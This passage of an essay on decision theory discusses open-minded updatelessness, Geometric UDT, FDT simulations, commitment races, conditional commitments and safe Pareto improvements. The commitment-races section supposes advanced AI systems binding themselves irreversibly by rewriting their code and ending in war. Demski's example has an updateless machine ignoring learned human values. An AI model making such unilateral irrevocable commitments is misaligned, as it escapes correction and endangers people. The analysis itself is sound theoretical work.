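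| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Dare if the predictor swerves, swerve if it dares | −1 | −1 |

If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice loses 10p on average by always daring and 1 by following the other policy. She should therefore plan to dare if p is below 1/10 and to give way if it is higher.

Suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans to dare, expecting the predictor to swerve, but it dares, and the idea of a crazy predictor now occurs to her. If she is "closed-minded", she sticks to her plan and they crash. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the outset, had she thought of it, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If her answer is one half, she swerves. If 100 Alices play, half of them facing each type, their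 total loss is 100 if they are open-minded and 500 if they are closed-minded, with all 500 coming from crashes with the crazy type.

This differs from updating on what the predictor did. If Alice updates, she always swerves once the predictor has dared, since −1 is better than −10. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have given the crazy type a probability of 1/20, she still dares, because always daring would have lost her only 0.5 on average. She remains updateless about everything except which possibilities there are. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

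Open-mindedness has a drawback, which Macé and colleagues call exploitability. A normal predictor can foresee that an Alice who answers "one half" will give way once she has thought of the crazy type. It therefore dares to make her think of it, and she loses 1 where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. They consider a rule under which the agent revises its policy only if doing so would not make it exploitable. Under that rule, Alice always dares in this game, and she loses 5 on average if the types are equally likely. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer a rule that is best by the revised prior. An Alice who accepts her revised prior has good reason to agree, because she does better if she loses 1 to every normal predictor than if she crashes into every crazy one.

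Schmied mentions the proposal in passing and thinks it "probably doesn't end up working", but gives no reason. One possible reason is that becoming aware of a possibility is hard to separate from getting evidence for it. Alice thinks of the crazy type only because she has just seen someone behave like one. She is supposed to work out what probability she should have given it before the game, but the daring predictor in front of her may influence her answer. If it pushes her answer towards 1, she is in effect updating on what she has seen.

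Macé and colleagues leave open how agents should set the revised prior, but they discuss some options. Alice could treat the two types as equally likely for lack of a reason to favour either, or think about how evolution might have produced drivers who like crashing. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, she would keep the ratios between the probabilities of the things she had already thought of. Critics have pointed out that becoming aware of something new can itself be a reason to change those ratios. Any principle that Alice settled on before the game would at least limit how far seeing a daring predictor could sway her, which is probably the best reply to the worry that revising the prior is just updating under another name. It would not help if she also thought of the principle too late.

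### Bargaining between hypotheses

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea of open-mindedness into a definite rule. In his example, a machine assigns equal probability to humans valuing puppies and to humans valuing rainbows, and it will find out which is right within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Finding out and then making the right thing is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50. A machine using UDT therefore learns what humans want and acts on it.

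The result changes if the values are "nosy", meaning that people who value rainbows also care how many rainbows there would have been in the world where humans value puppies, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while acting on what the machine learns is still worth only 95. So the updateless machine makes rainbows even after it has learned for certain that humans want puppies.

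Demski proposes treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, the machine does what an updating agent would do. If they can, it adopts the Nash bargaining solution, which is the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. In the nosy case, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Any change that benefits one harms the other, so the machine uses the fallback and gives humans whatever they turn out to value.

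An updateless agent could still have chosen this outcome, but with a different prior. A machine that gave puppies a probability of 10/19 would find all the policies equally good, including this one. Demski calls such a prior "fair" and the machine's prior of one half "honest". The machine therefore follows the instructions of a past self whose probabilities it has adjusted so that no hypothesis loses out completely.

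A commenter objected that if both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which is true, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski answered that this would be right if the even odds were the best description of what we want, but that if they describe our uncertainty about what we want, making only rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. His answer is persuasive for a machine meant to serve human values. It is less persuasive for an agent that trusts its own prior, because that agent would give up 5 units of expected utility for a guarantee it doesn't want.

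The rule's result also depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" count as separate hypotheses in the counterfactual mugging, any agreement to pay loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If both results belong to a single hypothesis about a fair coin, the agent pays. Demski himself points out a weakness when two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities. No policy can then do better under one without doing worse under the other, so the product of the gains is always zero, and the rule cannot favour even a policy that would do better under every other hypothesis.

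### Discarding all one's evidence

A commenter on Schmied's post asked why anyone would need to go back so far. In Newcomb's problem or the termite case, it seems enough to imagine committing just before first learning that one would face the problem. The homeowner would imagine committing before the termite letter arrived, but not before it was settled whether termites would move in. Schmied at first thought that cooperating with similar agents in distant parts of the universe might require going back further, but then agreed that it did not.

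Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if we went updateless "all the way" and set aside much of what we have learned, we might no longer have any particular reason to think our values are common in the universe, and might then give more weight to other values when deciding what to aim for. Schmied replied that someone who really went all the way would not know what kind of universe they were in, or even whether it was large enough to contain such agents. The commenter's version discards our evidence about our civilisation and values but keeps what physicists have told us about the size of the universe. Schmied, who admitted to still being confused about the subject, called this selective updatelessness nonsensical and suggested asking instead which possibilities we should regard as real or as mattering.

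Schmied is right that the commenter needs a reason for keeping some evidence and discarding the rest. But an agent that discards all of it isn't necessarily helpless, because its policy can still specify how to respond if astronomers report a vast universe. The agent cannot reduce the weight of the worlds in which they would have reported something else, but this limitation matters only in cases like Omega's coin.

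Selective updatelessness is also hard to avoid. In nearly every problem discussed so far, the usual answer comes from an idealised earlier self who knows the rules but not the observation. An agent that consults this self keeps some of its evidence and sets aside the rest. A puzzle's author makes this division by stating the rules, but outside puzzles the agent has to make it. The commenter's suggestion of going back to the first relevant experience is a reasonable way to do so, though it has an odd consequence in the arithmetic game. Someone who looked up the billionth digit of pi years ago, out of curiosity, would refuse Omega, while someone who looked it up only after hearing the rules would have to pay.

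## Environments made of other agents

A prior gives each environment a fixed weight. In the example of the $1 or $100 box, pranksters stayed just as common no matter how many agents left the dollar. Fixed weights are harder to justify when the environment consists of other agents that choose their own policies. A successful policy may spread, and agents that expect to meet it may change what they do.

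### FDT in a simulated population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper makes FDT and CDT agents compete in a simulated population. The program starts with 10,000 agents of different types. In each generation, it pairs them at random 100 times, has each pair play a game, and adds up the scores. It then copies 1% of the agents, choosing high scorers more often, and removes 1%, choosing low scorers more often. Topper also includes mutation, which switches 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

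The main game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. There are three types of agent. Cooperators always cooperate. CDT agents always defect, because a player gets 3 more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Before playing, every agent gets a signal of its opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time. Only FDT agents use it. They assume that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice, so they cooperate if the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise.

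The last column below gives the expected scores that Topper calculates for the first generation, when the three types are equally common. The other columns come from the terms that add up to those scores.

| | Against CDT | Against Cooperator | Against FDT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| CDT agent | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

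The FDT agents' whole lead comes from their encounters with each other. Against either of the other types, they do slightly worse than CDT agents do, because they sometimes misread an opponent and cooperate by mistake. When an FDT agent meets a CDT agent, the CDT agent does better, 4.30 to 3.85.

Topper then varied the accuracy of the signal. At 0.6 or below, FDT agents never cooperated and spread no faster than CDT agents. From about 0.65 they eventually took over. The payoffs explain this threshold. Cooperating on an "FDT" signal gains an agent 3 if its opponent is an FDT agent that has also read it correctly, and loses it 3 in every other case. If p is the accuracy of the signal and q is the probability that an opponent with an "FDT" signal really is an FDT agent, cooperating is worthwhile when

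p × q > 1/2

With three equally common types, q equals p, so the signal must be more than 71% accurate. But cooperators soon die out, and once the population is half FDT and half CDT, 64% is enough. At 65% accuracy, the FDT agents therefore defect at first and cooperate later.

FDT also took over when Topper started with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent, but only with mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about 9 to 1. Topper concludes that FDT agents can invade a CDT population, but not the reverse. But by Topper's account, the FDT agents began cooperating only when the two types were about equally common. Until then, everyone defected and both types earned the same, so FDT agents had no advantage in reproducing. Their numbers rose because mutation assigns types at random, which moves any unequal population toward an even split.

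It is also odd that a tenth of the population needed this help, because the formula implies that with a 90% accurate signal, FDT agents should cooperate once they make up about 6.5% of the population. With a 65% accurate signal, the threshold would be about 47%, which fits Topper's description much better, so perhaps the run used a weaker signal.

### Two more games

Topper's second game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The expected payoff per round is 9,910 for an FDT agent and 1,100 for a CDT agent. FDT spread so fast that after 200 generations, even a population that began as 100% CDT looked no different from populations that began with other mixes.

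Topper then picked the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT quickly took over in three of the six runs. An FDT agent takes one box only if the large prize is more than p/(2p − 1) times the small one, where p is the accuracy. The lowest accuracy in the three runs FDT won was 68.9%, which means the large prize must be more than about 1.8 times the small one for FDT agents to take one box. If the prizes are closer than that, FDT agents take both boxes too and the types tie.

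Each agent in this game plays alone against the predictor and never interacts with the others. Topper would rather settle the matter empirically than by philosophical argument, but critics such as Schwarz already accept that one-boxers end up richer, so the result does not answer their objection.

In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two-thirds of the average. Some agents guess at random. An FDT agent assumes that all other FDT agents will guess the same number it does, and picks the number that would then be two-thirds of the average. A CDT agent in the simulation takes account of the random and FDT agents but ignores the other CDT agents. With equal numbers of each type, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the resulting average. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, even if it begins with 80% CDT.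 Once the random guessers have gone, both types guess 0 and score equally.

CDT does badly here because of how Topper programmed it. A CDT agent can predict what other CDT agents will do. In a population of 10,000, its own guess hardly affects the average, so it loses almost nothing by treating the other guesses as independent of its own. If the CDT agents had predicted each other correctly, both types would have guessed 20 and tied. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow" and calls it an approximation.

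### Labels and acts

The prisoner's dilemma is the most interesting of the three games because the FDT agents gain from one another in it. But Topper assumes that two FDT agents with the same signal choose alike. Real agents that follow FDT might still differ in their beliefs or programming. If an opponent's choice matched the agent's own only 80% of the time, cooperating would earn 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and defecting would earn 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. Defecting would be better if their choices matched less than 75% of the time.

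Topper also treats CDT agents as fixed defectors. CDT prescribes defection in a single round, but a CDT agent that knew about the signal in advance would want to rewrite itself into something that FDT agents recognise and cooperate with. The simulation doesn't allow this.

The signal also makes the game unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because it depends on the agent's decision theory regardless of what the agent does. If a CDT agent decided to cooperate, FDT opponents would still usually identify it as a CDT agent and defect. An FDT agent that somehow gave off CDT signals would do best to defect every time, as CDT agents do. So CDT agents lose because of their signal, even though they make the best choice available to any agent that gives it off. The transparent boxes are fairer in this respect, since the predictor forecasts what the agent will do.

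Suppose some agents are mimics, which give off the same signals as FDT agents but always defect. In a population of FDT agents, a mimic gets 10 whenever its opponent's signal is "FDT" and 4 otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The FDT agents average only 6.7 against each other, so mimics would spread. Once mimics made up more than four-ninths of the population, the FDT agents would stop cooperating, because an "FDT" signal would no longer be reliable enough. The FDT takeover in Topper's simulation therefore depends on there being no mimics.

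Topper argues that intentions are hard to hide. If faces and mannerisms gave nothing away, poker would only involve studying the cards, and some researchers think human intelligence evolved partly to detect and conceal lies. Artificial agents might be able to read each other's source code. This is a good argument for a signal that reveals what an agent is about to do, which would expose mimics, make the game fair, and give even an agent with no interest in decision theory a reason to be trustworthy. Topper allows for such signals in general, but in the prisoner's dilemma the signal reveals an agent's type rather than what it is about to do.

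### Demanding $9

The agents in Topper's simulations never try to gain an advantage over each other by committing first. One of Schmied's readers feared they had committed to demand $9 out of $10, which is one way to try this. Suppose each agent names the amount it insists on, and both get nothing if the amounts add up to more than $10. If both demand $9, both get nothing.

Whether the commitment pays depends on the rest of the population. Suppose a share r of the other agents will accept $1 if that is all they can get, and the rest insist on $5. Then

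expected payoff of demanding $9 = r × $9

expected payoff of demanding $5 = $5

so demanding $9 is better only if r is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. If 60 agents in every 100 would accept $1, demanding $9 earns $5.40 on average.

The accepters can make the same calculation. Suppose that 20 of the 60 accepters decide to demand $9 themselves, and that accepters who meet each other split the money evenly.

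| Policy | 60 accept, 40 insist on $5 | 40 accept, 40 insist on $5, 20 demand $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand $9 | $5.40 | $3.60 |
| Insist on $5 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Accept what the other leaves | $5.00 | $4.20 |

The most profitable policy has become the least profitable, because other agents adopted it.

An agent with a universal precommitment has to estimate these shares before it can work out what it would have committed to. If it knows that its opponent has the same decision function and the same information, it can rule out getting $9, because both will make the same demand, so it will ask for $5. But if two FDT agents each believe that the other's choice is independent of their own and that the other is 60% likely to give way, both will demand $9 and get nothing, because neither knows that the other is reasoning in the same way.

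The outcome also changes if the others can read the agent's policy before they make their demands. An agent known to accept $1 will then get $1 every time. An agent known to insist on $5 gets $5 from everyone who reads its policy in time, but nothing from anyone who has already committed to $9. One compromise is to accept $1 55% of the time. Someone who demands $9 can then expect only $4.95, less than they would get by asking for $5, so a reader of the policy has no reason to demand more. The agent still gets an average of 55 cents from those who committed to $9 without reading the policy. But the compromise works only if both sides agree that $5 is the fair share, and when the agent meets someone who has committed to $9, both still get nothing 45% of the time.

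### Commitment races

If others will adapt to whatever an agent has already committed to, the agent has a reason to commit before they do. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this incentive can lead to disaster for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw away its steering wheel wins, since the other will then swerve. If both throw their wheels away before either has seen the other do so, they crash.

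The race depends on whether an agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time. Thinking longer is therefore risky, because the agent may learn of a commitment that it will then feel compelled to accommodate. As a group, such agents would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each does better individually by committing early, when it knows less.

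According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. This complicates the case for the great commitment, which Schmied thinks everyone should make without delay. Refusing deters the mechanical blackmailer only because she has not committed first. If she had already bound herself to send the letter whatever she predicted, a policy of refusing would cost the victim $1,000,000. She might also follow a universal precommitment and conclude that she would have bound herself if she had thought of it first, and her victim can reason the same way about refusing. If both may rely on commitments they never actually made, there is no way to determine which of them committed first.

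Agents with good intentions can get into the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a reasonable request. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

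The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards can produce different splits. Suppose A and B have $10 to divide, and B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, so A gets $6.67 of a possible $10 and B gets $3.33 of a possible $5. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands total $11.67. Each thinks its own demand is fair and the other is a bully.

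Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early may make them choose before they have thought of the problem. In reply to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, Kokotajlo says that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large. Kokotajlo also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad to have been unable to make that resolution binding.

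The argument is strongest for agents that give in to any commitment they learn about. If most agents refuse to reward others for committing first, racing to commit gains little and often leads to fights. So whether an agent should hurry to commit depends on which agents it expects to meet, as does the decision to demand $9. It risks being wrong about this and unable to change course.

### Conditional commitments

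A commitment can also depend on what others have committed to, as when a shop promises to match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows how much such conditional commitments can achieve in principle.

They illustrate the idea with a divorce. Each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with payoffs like those of a prisoner's dilemma, and can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side's lawyer is also flexible, and is aggressive otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate. Topper's FDT agents behave much like flexible lawyers who sometimes mistake each other for tough ones.

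Carelessly worded conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. To avoid this, Kalai and colleagues require each commitment device to respond to the other player's device, such as the text of the advertisement, rather than to the resulting act. Each device must also specify a definite act for every device the other player might use.

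They prove that for any two-player game with finitely many strategies, there is a set of such devices that can support any feasible payoffs as an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the other did their worst. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing device alone. Players can also choose to play the original game without a device. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one about repeated games, and here the players can get the benefits of repetition in a game they play only once.

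*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players with private information, who can agree to reveal it only if others do something in return. In some of its examples, an efficient outcome is possible with conditional revelation but not with unconditional revelation.

The folk theorem resolves the prisoner's dilemma but not the bargaining problem, because it allows too many equilibria. In the $10 game, two agents could each use a device that commits them to asking for $5 if the other has a matching device and for all $10 if it doesn't. Neither could gain by switching devices, but the same can be true of a pair of devices that splits the money $9 to $1. If one agent uses its device from the first pair and the other uses its device from the second, both may get nothing.

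DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how two agents can fail to coordinate even if each agent's program can read the other's. Two people want to meet. If they both choose slot 1, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, slot 3 gives each of them 1, and they get nothing if they choose different slots. Each thinks the other has probably written a program that tries for its owner's favourite slot but gives way if the other program won't. The best reply is a program that always chooses its owner's favourite slot, so both submit one and they fail to meet. Being able to read each other doesn't help the programs coordinate, because neither program's choice depends on what it reads.

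### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to let agents keep making incompatible demands but reduce the resulting damage. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements, even if the people concerned have no idea how the original game would have gone.

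In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. By default both commissions raise an army, since having one is better whatever the other country does, and if both claim the desert there is a devastating war. The parliaments can instead tell their commissions that any claim must be made by sending only a political leader, and that they should treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice with the same apparent payoffs, so they should decide as they would have before. If they would have gone to war, there is a harmless quarrel instead, and if one would have backed down, it still does.

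Suppose that each country loses 100 in a war and nothing in a quarrel between leaders. Each country then avoids an average loss of 10 if the commissions would have clashed in one case out of ten, and 50 if they would have clashed in half of all cases. The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions would have clashed, or to agree on who deserves the desert.

The guarantee requires that the commissions have no interests of their own, never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and play any two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must apply only if the other gives matching ones, because a country could otherwise gain by sending its army against an unarmed neighbour. Even under these assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement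 is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

In some games one side can make such a change alone. An early version of this idea was the *surrogate goal*, a new and otherwise pointless goal that an agent adopts so that people will threaten it instead of something that really matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post in 2017. For example, a blackmail victim might come to dread the publication of a meaningless string of letters as much as that of a real secret. If the blackmailer then threatened to publish the string and did so, no real harm would follow. But she would switch to this threat only if she believed it worked at least as well as the original one.

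A critic can object that people will make bolder demands once they know a clash will be harmless. In the desert example, the commissions are supposed to treat a quarrel as if it were a war, which should keep their demands the same. But the parliaments know that a quarrel would not be a war, and might appoint more aggressive commissions. If each side expects this of the other, neither has much reason to accept the arrangement.

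A game may also have several safe improvements, some better for one side and some for the other, so the agents have to bargain over which to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to this problem for agents that submit programs. Each program makes its usual demand, but if the demands conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, they look for an outcome that both accept and that is better than the conflict. In the meeting example, two stubborn programs of this kind could fall back on slot 3 and get 1 each instead of nothing.

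DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. This is because a player can offer this fallback without giving the other player more than that player's own worst efficient deal, so the other has no new reason to bargain harder. If the efficient deals in the $10 game range from $9 and $1 to $1 and $9, two agents that both demand $9 are sure of at least $1 each, which is no worse for either than having given in. But the agents may do no better than this minimum, as DiGiovanni and colleagues also show, so $8 of the $10 can still be wasted.

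The result assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that the players submit them simultaneously. Each player must also be certain that the others will not treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. This last assumption is substantial in commitment races, because an agent that has resolved to punish any sign of weakness might punish a willingness to renegotiate.

More recent work changes parts of this picture. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers commitments that others can check only afterwards, and finds that deciding whether a safe improvement exists is easy in some settings and computationally hard in others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies someone who chooses which game a group of agents will play. The chooser may be able to tell that one game will turn out better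 than another, without predicting the result of either, by assuming that certain outcomes of the two games correspond. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

All these remedies work only if the agents' commitments allow for them. An agent that has irrevocably bound itself to demand $9, with no provision for renegotiating, cannot add one when it meets another like itself. An agent with a universal precommitment is better off in principle, since it can reason that it would have included such a provision if it had thought of it. But an unwritten provision helps only if the other side's program can recognise it and predict that the agent will honour it.
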